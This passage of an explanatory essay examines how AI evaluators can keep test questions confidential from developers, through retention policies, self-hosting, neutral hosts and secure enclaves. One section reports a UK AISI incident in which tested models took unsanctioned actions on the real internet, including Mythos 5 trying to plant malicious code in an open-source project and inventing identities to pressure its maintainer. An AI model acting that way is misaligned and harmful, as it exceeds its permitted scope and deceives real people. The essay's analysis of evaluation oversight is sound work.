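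The episode supports the claim that people will go after lightly guarded access, but gives less support to the claim that a developer able to inspect its traffic will catch them. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks, then contained the access within 90 minutes. According to rud.is, the August risk report also disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers that went unnoticed there for eleven months. A developer has to look for the right thing in its records, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it had not considered its human feedback platforms, where the contractors worked, as a source of risk.

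Bucknall and colleagues want more privacy for evaluators but accept that developers have legitimate worries. Outside testing normally includes a safe harbour, an agreement that lets the evaluator do things the ordinary terms of use forbid. A developer could check afterwards that the evaluator kept to the agreement, but may reasonably want to know while the test is still running. It may also want assurance that the evaluator protects what it has been given. A nonprofit with a dozen staff may keep the key to an unguarded model on an ordinary laptop, and the developer would share the blame if someone stole the key.

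Suppose a thief copied the virology evaluator's key and used it to send 20 questions about producing a real pathogen among the evaluator's 500. The developer's filters would flag all 520, since all are about dangerous biology, and a reviewer at the developer could read them and still not know which ones belonged to the test. The evaluator could tell immediately by comparing the list with its script's record of what it sent. So even if the developer can read the traffic, it still has to work with the evaluator.

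### When tests reached the outside world

Several incidents in 2026 strengthened the case for supervising evaluators. In each, the danger came from the model being tested, and the people running the test were slow to notice it.

The best documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

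The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and had the developers' cyber filters turned off, which was common practice in such tests. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the evaluation. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour of that alert. They then checked all the runs using automated scans of the transcripts and a manual review by experts.

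AISI therefore held the transcripts needed for the investigation. In its account, AISI credits the discovery to its own security team and mentions no warning from either developer. In October it published a further study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had acted this way. An evaluator can do this kind of work without a developer's logs if it has kept the transcripts.

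Anthropic held the records in a separate group of incidents. Claude models had gained access to real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them. They were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. To look for other cases, Anthropic scanned a large body of transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could not have made this check without stored transcripts.

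The incidents are a strong reason for somebody to keep a full record of a dangerous test and watch it as it happens, but they don't show that it has to be the developer. A zero-retention agreement covers the developer's copy, and the evaluator can keep its own for as long as it likes. The evaluator may need to keep it for more than 30 days, since AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. AISI could also share its records with others after the event. Anthropic left the AISI incident out of its September assessment but said there that it planned to study those transcripts too.

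Defenders of inspection can reasonably answer that AISI is an unusually capable evaluator. It has government backing and its own security team, and it still missed the behaviour for days. A smaller organization might have missed it altogether, or found it and kept quiet to protect its access to future models. AISI chose to publish and intends to have METR review the incident independently, but a developer that sees the traffic doesn't have to rely on the evaluator to be so candid.

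The incidents also change what an inspector would need to see. To learn whether a model is attacking a real website, someone has to watch what it does, especially where it connects. The test questions are little help. AISI's own remedies are finer controls on internet access and real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. The institute can run both on its own machines. But the transcript of an agentic test mixes the model's actions with the test environment, so a developer that inspects it for misbehaviour also sees the fake company network and the planted password.

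### The argument from collaboration

Another, friendlier reason for developers to want to see a test is that they could help improve it. By 2023 Anthropic had worked with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC, which is unrelated to the ARC Prize, was testing whether Anthropic's models could gather resources, copy themselves or become hard to shut down. Anthropic expected the work to be simple but ended up assigning people to it full time.

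ARC kept some details of its approach from Anthropic, as auditors usually do. When the final report arrived, Anthropic's staff realised they could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult research in itself, and that most people who are good at it work at the developers. An evaluator who does this badly may conclude that a model is safer than it is.

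The same article gives examples of how small the mistakes can be. Changing the labels on a multiple-choice test from (A) to (1), or adding a space before an answer, could change a model's accuracy by about five percentage points. HELM, a set of benchmarks run by Stanford University, used the same question format for every model. Anthropic had trained its models to expect a different format, so it thought their HELM results were misleading.

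The developer can solve most of these problems without seeing the evaluator's questions. Anthropic, for example, could tell an evaluator which format to use, which settings get the best results from the model and which techniques its own testers rely on. Bucknall and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. They grant that the developer often knows best how to test its own model, and that working apart from it can make a test less effective. But they argue that giving evaluators more access and information would provide much of the benefit of working with the developer. Evaluators would sometimes spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think the greater independence may be worth it.

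Their reply works best for advice that applies to any test. It works less well when the difficulty lies in one task, because a developer can't explain why the model fails on a question without seeing it. An evaluator could write a few similar practice questions for the developer and keep the real ones confidential. It could also show the developer its methods after the test, then run a second round with new questions. Anthropic's remark was about ARC's "audit approach", and an evaluator can describe its approach without sharing the questions.

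The developer's incentives also differ from one test to another. It wants a high score on a benchmark of ability, so it has good reason to help the evaluator, but a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities may delay the release of its product. Anthropic said that it would have liked to help ARC find more concerning behaviour, and there is no reason to doubt it, but an evaluator who depends on the developer to bring out the model's worst behaviour has to trust that the developer is really trying.

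### What the rule cost

The clearest drawback of Anthropic's rule so far is that some tests didn't take place on time. When Fable 5 came out, ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the semi-private tasks for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts for the same reason. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI did publish scores, so the public still had independent measurements. But a retention rule tends to drive away the evaluators who guard their questions most carefully, and their scores are the least likely to have been inflated by contamination.

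ARC Prize Foundation tested other Anthropic models in the meantime. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified results on the semi-private tasks for Opus 5, which was released in July. Opus 5 is not a Covered Model, so the 30-day rule did not apply and ordinary zero retention was available. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* also listed scores for the Fable models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Covered Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
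|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes | 98.5% | 89.2% | No score |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | No | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Yes | 97.5% | 90.0% | No score |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | No | 98.5% | 93.3% | No score |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize lists these scores without stating the data terms behind them. Anthropic probably agreed not to keep the tasks, since the foundation requires zero data retention from every provider it tests and had said it would publish on that condition. Anthropic's temporary offer of zero retention for Fable covered only customers' internal business applications, so a public benchmark would more likely fall under one of its case-by-case approvals. The missing ARC-AGI-3 scores don't indicate that retention was still an obstacle, since Opus 5.5 has none either.

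If that is right, Anthropic found that it could do without stored records for some customers it trusted. This weakens the strictest version of the view, that any unmonitored channel is too dangerous to allow. A defender could say that Anthropic chose those customers carefully and meant to go without records only until it had a system that stores the data with the customer. But evaluators could ask for the same treatment on the same grounds, since the developer usually knows them well and has a written agreement with them.

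The case for inspection also varies a great deal with the test. ARC's puzzles test whether a model can work out patterns in coloured grids, and the foundation can run them on Fable 5 with all its safeguards on. A thief who stole that account would get little that an ordinary customer doesn't have. But if the virology evaluator tests Mythos 5, it sends dangerous questions to a model without safeguards. Someone who stole its key could do serious harm, so the developer has good reason to insist that someone monitor the traffic. The virology questions are also the ones that a government would least want kept on a company's servers for 30 days.

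## The view that the evaluator should host the model

An evaluator can avoid sending its questions to the developer by running the model itself. Question 212 of the virology test would then travel only between the evaluator's own computers, and the evaluator would decide what to log and how long to keep it. The evaluator wouldn't need the developer to promise confidentiality, because the developer would never receive the question.

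Hosting the model keeps test queries confidential only if the evaluator controls the network as well as the machine. If the developer wrote the program that runs the model's weights, that program could in principle send every query back to the developer. Disconnecting the machine from the internet prevents this, but a test that requires the model to browse real websites is harder to isolate.

The main difficulty is getting the weights, because most leading models are closed. An evaluator testing a closed model this way needs a host that the developer will trust with the weights, such as a government facility, a neutral third party or a cloud company. The evaluator must also trust that host with its questions.

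### Downloading open weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls it trivial for evaluators to keep their prompts private with such models. US government testers already do this. In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers instead of using an API from Z.ai or any other host. Z.ai therefore received none of CAISI's private tests, which included 30 requests for help with malicious hacking and a set of sensitive biology questions.

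Hosting a model takes some skill. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests to check for mistakes in its setup. On mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without that prompt.

The evaluator also needs a lot of hardware. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need three of them. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least eight, and more to leave much room for the questions and answers.

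Most evaluators would have to rent such machines. Trask and colleagues point out that, in theory, a company that rents out computers can see all the data on them. Only the evaluator's staff and, potentially, the cloud company's staff could then read the queries. That is still an improvement if the cloud company has no stake in the score, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models.

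CAISI has considered giving up some of this control for convenience. In early 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), looked for companies that could host newly released open-weight models for CAISI at short notice. According to Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, the agency specified that the host should not retain inference data, meaning the queries and the model's answers. CAISI would then have relied again on a promise of zero retention, but from a company whose model it wasn't testing.

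#### When only some of the models are open

Evaluators usually want to compare open models with closed ones, and running the test on closed models exposes it anyway. CAISI has a non-public benchmark, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. It ran PortBench on both open and closed models, and reached the closed ones through cloud-based API services. The table shows the results alongside those on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs.

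| Model | How CAISI ran it | PortBench (non-public) | SWE-Bench Verified (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Own servers | 41.7% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Own servers | 43.8% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | API | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | API | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | API | 80.1% | 89.6% |

GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 14 points on the public test and by 38 on the private one. The two benchmarks measure different skills, so the difference between these gaps doesn't prove that anyone trained on the public answers, but it helps explain why CAISI wants a software test that no model has seen. CAISI kept PortBench away from Z.ai by hosting GLM-5.2 itself, but it still had to send the same material to services that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If those services or the developers behind them kept a copy, the next GPT or Claude could have an advantage over the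 next GLM on PortBench.

Self-hosting also doesn't prove that customers get the model the evaluator tested. CAISI warns that tests of the companies' APIs may give different results, especially for security and safeguards, since a developer can add filters to its service that aren't included in the downloaded model.

#### Testing late and behind the frontier

An evaluator that tests only models it can download will miss the most capable ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that the gap is also larger on long simulated attacks than on narrow tasks.

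Open-weight developers don't always publish the weights on release day. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before that date. The two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests, which they attribute to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because they based it on one public benchmark of 41 tasks. They may have been unwilling to send more private tests to a server they didn't control, or the server may have been unsuitable for other reasons. Clark quotes AISI's plan to put Kimi K3 through its usual comparison once the weights were public.

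According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August because the model was skilled at hacking. Selected security partners tested it during the wait. If other developers follow this practice, evaluators outside the selected group will wait longest for private access to the open models they most need to test for danger.

### Weights in a government facility

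Governments already run buildings and networks designed to protect secrets, so a developer may trust a government with a closed model. The best-known case involves the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic told Wired in 2025 that it had placed a then-leading version of Claude in a top-secret environment so that the agency could test whether the model increased nuclear risks. The agency later tested newer versions in its own secure cloud.

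An ordinary API would hardly have been possible here, because an expert can't ask realistic questions about bomb design without revealing classified information. In a classified environment, only the agency's cleared staff and any cleared contractors who run the machines can read the queries. Anthropic learns only what the agency chooses to tell it. The public learns even less, so the arrangement can make a model safer without giving outsiders a result they can check.

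Few other evaluators could arrange this. Even within the US government, the renamed CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, according to NIST, and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on other work. Tlaie and Farrell expect states to resist letting foreign evaluators inspect AI systems on site because they fear espionage. A request to copy an American model's weights to a facility in another country would probably meet even more resistance.

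### Why developers keep the weights

Trask and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, no external evaluator had received frontier weights "in the clear" to protect a benchmark. "In the clear" means unencrypted, so the evaluator could run or copy the model freely. They added that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests. Some of these tests examine or alter the model's internal calculations, and others must give exactly the same result when repeated offline.

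The two statements are compatible, since an evaluator can work with weights on the developer's machines without taking a copy. Trask and colleagues add that this level of access tends to go to people with deep ties to the developer, such as its own employees. Many of the paper's contributors work at Google, so they should know Google's practice well but may not know every agreement its rivals have made. The nuclear tests are nearly a counterexample, though their purpose was to protect classified knowledge, not a benchmark. This evidence suggests that developers will share weights when a test is impossible without them, but have not yet done so solely to protect the evaluator's privacy.

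Developers are reluctant because they have much more to lose than most evaluators. A developer can cancel a leaked API key but can't recall leaked weights, and a thief who has the weights can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium when an evaluator can only send queries, because a thief could train an imitation on the answers. They rate it as high when the evaluator can read the weights, because someone could then copy the model exactly. They also rate the risk of accidental exposure as low with query access and high with access to the weights.

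Hurel and colleagues use Meta's LLaMA as their example of an accidental leak. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The case shows that a leak can be complete and permanent, but Meta had put few restrictions on what recipients could do with the model. A government institute with a locked-down server would be a much safer host, and Hurel and colleagues left government regulators out of their study.

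A nonprofit evaluator that hosted a model would have to defend itself against more capable attackers than it is used to. Tlaie and Farrell describe a scenario in which a state breaks into an evaluator's systems through previously unknown software flaws and steals the weights, and they rate the attacker's resources and determination at the top of their scale. A dozen-person evaluator that only sends queries is a minor target. If it held a copy of a leading model, it would need guarded premises, vetted staff and constant monitoring, and would have to pay for them even in months when it ran no tests. Each additional evaluator with a copy would also give thieves another place to attack.

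Some of the usual precautions against theft would undo the privacy that hosting is meant to provide. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that include environments that prevent exports, staff screening, and logging and reviewing each session. If the developer reviews the sessions, it can read the 500 virology questions. The developer and evaluator would have to agree on records that show only whether anyone had tried to copy the weights, such as the volume of data leaving the machine.

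MedPerf, a platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, is a more encouraging precedent from medicine. It lets institutions such as hospitals test AI models on patient data without the data leaving the institution. The model is brought to the data, as supporters of evaluator hosting want. But a leaked program for reading brain scans would do far less harm than a leaked frontier model, and the law gives hospitals a stronger reason to keep patient records on site than any benchmark maker has to keep its test questions there.

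New laws could force developers to hand over weights, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a poorly drafted legal duty to submit to outside tests could give evaluators too much power and seriously weaken the security of the models.

### A neutral party that holds both

If the developer and the evaluator won't share their secrets with each other, both could share them with a neutral intermediary. Bucknall and colleagues suggest one that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. In the virology test, the intermediary would receive the weights from the developer and the 500 questions from the evaluator. It would run the test, send the answers to the evaluator for marking, and delete its copies.

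This would resolve the conflict over supervision as well as the one over storage, and it requires no new technology. The intermediary could read the full record and assure the developer that the evaluator had kept to the agreed topics, without revealing any of the questions. It could also confirm that the same version of the model had answered all 500 questions.

ARC Prize Foundation's competition works roughly this way, which lets the foundation use the fully private tasks that it won't send to commercial APIs. Entrants upload their programs to Kaggle, a competition platform, which runs them offline on the hidden tasks and returns a score. The entrants don't see the tasks, and their programs can't send them anywhere. The offline requirement also excludes any closed model that runs only behind an API. The fully private set has therefore ranked systems whose makers were willing to upload them.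 These makers gave up little by doing so, because they have to publish their code to collect a prize.

Kaggle also shows how hard it is to find a host that everyone considers neutral. Google owns it, and Google's own models appear in the foundation's published results. A rival developer might hesitate to upload a closed model worth billions of dollars to a Google subsidiary, whatever the contract terms, although nothing suggests that Kaggle has ever misused the tasks.

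Both sides have to trust the intermediary because it can read the queries and, unless some technical barrier prevents it, copy the weights. The evaluator has to trust it not to pass questions to the developer, which may be a larger customer or may pay for the test. The developer has to trust the intermediary to keep out the same state-backed thieves it fears could steal the weights from an evaluator. If several developers and evaluators used one intermediary, a single break-in could expose all of their secrets. But one well-funded host is easier to defend and inspect than a dozen small ones, and the intermediary gains nothing from a higher score.

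Bucknall and colleagues expect the politics to be difficult, since developers would have to give up some control over how outsiders test their models. A developer might accept a government institute in its own country, or a company it already pays to run its models, as the host. CAISI seems to be looking for ways to rely less on trust. In March 2026 it announced joint research with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on secret data, on how to run evaluations when the model or the benchmark must stay confidential (CAISI, 2026). One approach is to run the test in a secure enclave, whose contents the host can't read.

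### Buying the model from a cloud company

Cloud companies already host some closed models. A customer of Amazon Bedrock sends queries to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which runs the model on its own infrastructure. Until June 2026, this partly shielded evaluators' queries from Anthropic. Queries to every Claude model before Fable 5 stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), so AWS handled the virology questions but Anthropic did not receive them. An evaluator needed only an ordinary customer account, not a special agreement with Anthropic.

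That changed with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the terms AWS published in June, customers could use these models only if they chose a setting called "provider_data_share", under which AWS kept their data and shared it with the model's maker. Anthropic's 30-day rule then applied to the queries just as it did on the company's API. *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, a commentary by the security firm Securosis, complained that Bedrock had become a "passthrough" and quoted AWS's warning that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

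The terms seem to have softened since, but the companies' documents don't fully agree. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page on its European site that also covers the later Fable 5.1, says that AWS itself stores all traffic to the Fable models for up to 30 days for automated checks. Anthropic tells users of its coding tool that data retained through Bedrock or Google Cloud "stays in your provider's environment". The most likely explanation is that AWS now stores the traffic it used to pass on. That would be better for evaluators, since Anthropic's engineers couldn't come across the test questions in their own logs. But Anthropic's reviewers may still have access to data stored at AWS, so an evaluator should ask both companies whether those reviewers can see flagged conversations there.

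Other models on Bedrock have different terms. According to AWS, Claude models released before Fable 5 kept the old terms, so an evaluator can still test them with retention set to "none". For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, though eligible customers can ask for zero data retention. So AWS would probably store none of a set of colour-grid puzzles, but it might store most of the virology questions unless the evaluator had arranged an exemption first.

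Keeping the data on Google Cloud gives an evaluator some protection from Anthropic, but none from Google when the model under test is Gemini, because Google is then both host and developer. Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic, so both have some stake in how Claude performs. An evaluator who tests Claude through either of them still relies on the host's promise to keep the queries confidential, although the host did not build the model.

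## The view that secure hardware should hide each side's secrets from the other

An evaluator could use someone else's computer without having to trust the owner's promises if the hardware stopped the owner from reading the data. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips that are meant to do this by creating a secure enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, and several cloud companies rent out machines that have one. Supporters of this view want the evaluator to put its questions, and the developer its model, into the same enclave. The model would answer the questions there, and neither side would see what the other had brought. Trask and colleagues call this a double-blind evaluation.

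A secure enclave lets the evaluator test a model without receiving its weights or relying on the developer to delete anything. Google DeepMind tried the method on one of its closed models in 2026. But an enclave is only as trustworthy as the people who make the chip, write the software and control the building, and in that pilot Google did most of these jobs itself.

### How an enclave works

An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip uses these to derive a private key, with which it signs statements, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so an outsider can tell a genuine chip from a program that imitates one. If someone extracts the secrets, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, the signatures no longer prove that a statement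 came from a genuine chip.

The chip encrypts everything an enclave holds in memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. If an administrator at the cloud company copied the memory while a model was working on question 212 of the virology test, the copy would be scrambled. Large models run mostly on GPUs, which need the same protection. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU and, on machines with several GPUs, the links between them.

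Encrypting the enclave's memory would not protect the evaluator's questions if a program inside the enclave sent them to the developer. The evaluator therefore needs to know exactly which software is inside, and attestation is meant to let it check. As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of the code that changes if anyone alters even a single character. The chip then signs all the measurements in an attestation report.

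A dishonest operator could save a genuine report, replace the software and show the old report to the next evaluator. To prevent this, the evaluator sends the enclave a fresh random number and accepts only a report that includes it. The enclave also creates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report. The evaluator uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, so it knows that its questions are going to the enclave described in the report.

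The evaluator still has to know which software a fingerprint belongs to, and reproducible builds let it check this. The software's makers publish the source code and set up the build so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. The evaluator can do this itself or leave it to an auditor it trusts. If someone has substituted different software, a single honest person can expose it by rebuilding the code and publishing the mismatch. The published software also has to be safe, so the operating system must have its screen, keyboard and remote login disabled. Otherwise an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip had signed the report.

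Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's own firmware, because the manufacturers keep that code secret. Trask and colleagues think this adds little risk because the user already trusts the manufacturer to sign the report, and because every customer's chip runs the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one evaluator. Nvidia's part of the system gives more reason for caution. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and they had to reconstruct how it works before they could study its security. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, warns that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct."

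### Protecting two users from each other

Cloud companies sell enclaves to protect a customer from the cloud company. A double-blind evaluation has two customers in the same enclave, and each wants protection from the other as well.

Trask and colleagues begin with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short open-source program that takes both balances, outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would read the code, check that the enclave's report matched it, and only then send their balance.

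This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In an AI evaluation, the programs contain secrets too. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, shows how the model is built, and the evaluator's code may contain its scoring method. Neither side wants to show its code to the other, but code that nobody has read might copy everything in the enclave and send it out.

The proposed solution is to check the basic operations that make up the secret code. Even a model with a secret design mostly adds and multiplies large arrays of numbers, using open-source libraries such as PyTorch. Adding two arrays cannot send data over a network, so the two sides can agree on an allow-list of harmless operations like this. The developer blacks out the secret parts of its code, and a program in the enclave confirms that those parts use only operations on the list. The evaluator doesn't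 learn how the model combines the operations, but it knows that none of them opens a connection to the outside.

The evaluator can black out its scoring method in the same way, but its allow-list must be stricter, excluding operations that could reveal the developer's secrets as well as those that use the network. The evaluator's code handles the model's output and produces results that leave the enclave, so a dishonest evaluator could try to leak information about the model in a score.

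### The seven steps

OpenMined's software, PySyft, manages the exchange between the two sides. In the virology test, the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe would go like this:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code. The evaluator gathers its 500 questions and scoring code, and the two confirm that they want to run the test.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
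3. Both ask the enclave for an attestation report and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its secrets, such as invented questions in the right format. The other side uses the mock to write and test its code. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its real data and code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
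6. Each side reviews the visible code from the other, checks that the hidden parts use only allowed operations, and gives its approval.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they chose beforehand. It then shuts down.

If the results go only to the evaluator, the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, so it can't estimate the score and prepare a rebuttal before publication. But the developer still knows that a test is taking place and chooses which weights to upload, so an enclave doesn't prove that the evaluator tested the model that customers use. The evaluator could compare a hash of the uploaded weights with one from the public service, but only if the developer ran that service in enclaves too.

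### A rehearsal in 2024

OpenMined first tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this trial, which used no secret material. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

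The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing, reviewing and approving the computation. Participants found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and some wanted a simple sign of security like the lock icon in a web browser.

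The rehearsal showed that two organizations could follow the procedure, but it couldn't test whether either would trust it with something valuable. It also didn't address one of the hardest problems, because the evaluator could see the model's entire design.

### The pilots of 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. The evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), worked with MLCommons to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) write in *AILuminate* that the benchmark measures how well a system resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour in 12 hazard categories.

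The prompts came from an MLCommons reserve set that no model had ever processed, so a failure of the enclave could have exposed unused test material. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's outputs and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on the same model, with private prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

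| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 pilot with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, closed |
| Test material | Five rows of a public dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts |
| Developer taking part | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Main processor | AMD | Intel |
| GPU | One Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia H100 |
| Who checked the attestation report | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
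| Model code | Visible to the evaluator | Partly hidden, and not all of it checked |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. This was an advance on 2024 because a leading developer and two evaluators put assets they cared about into the same enclave. Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used, how the model scored or how long the test took, so the pilots are evidence that the method can work, but not of what resources it requires.

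The participants also wrote the accounts of the pilots. Trask is affiliated with Google and OpenMined, and Google was an early funder of PySyft. AVERI had the most reason to look for weaknesses, and its staff helped write the paper.

### How strong the guarantee was

In Google DeepMind's announcement, Isaac and colleagues wrote that Google's cloud technology made it possible to "cryptographically verify" that the test data and the model both stayed private. The technical paper is more careful and acknowledges several points on which the evaluator had to trust Google.

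The first concerns the model's code, some of which went into the enclave without an outsider inspecting it or the allow-list covering it. Gemini runs partly on proprietary software, and the team decided that rewriting it to use only open-source operations would take too much engineering for this project. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. If that code had contained a forgotten logging function that sent data to another server, the allow-list wouldn't have caught it.

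The operating system was also hard to verify. Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so an outsider can't produce an identical copy. AVERI could compare the fingerprint in the report with the one Google published, but it couldn't confirm that the published code produces that fingerprint.

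Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires an evaluator to trust Google more.

These gaps matter more because Google is both the cloud company and the developer of the model being tested. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe if the user believes the cloud company and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude against it. That belief is reasonable for a hospital renting a machine from Google, but less reasonable for an evaluator testing Gemini, because Google would have a motive to read the questions. Google also supplied the uninspected code, the operating system and the service that attested to the enclave.

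The pilot therefore gave an evaluator less protection against deliberate cheating than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests, but much better protection against accidents. An engineer who copied the enclave's memory or disk by mistake would get only encrypted data, and a leak would require a fault in the uninspected code or a deliberate attack. Since an accidental leak is the most likely harm, this is a large improvement on a promise not to keep logs.

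Some of the gaps look easier to close than others. Someone other than Google could verify the attestation report, as Microsoft and Nvidia did in 2024. The proprietary code is harder, but *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to check such code without disclosing it. An auditing program, running in its own enclave, would examine the code and certify that it has a certain property. If the program could show that Gemini's software had no way to send data out, Google wouldn't need to rewrite or reveal that software.

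### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

Even with perfect software, secure hardware protects each side's secrets only if the chip's keys stay secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the attack works on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 chips, including fully updated Intel machines. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

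The attacker needs physical access to the server. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also take control of the operating system's kernel, and the attack then takes about three minutes. These conditions would stop a thief on the internet but not the machine's owner, who already has physical access and controls the operating system.

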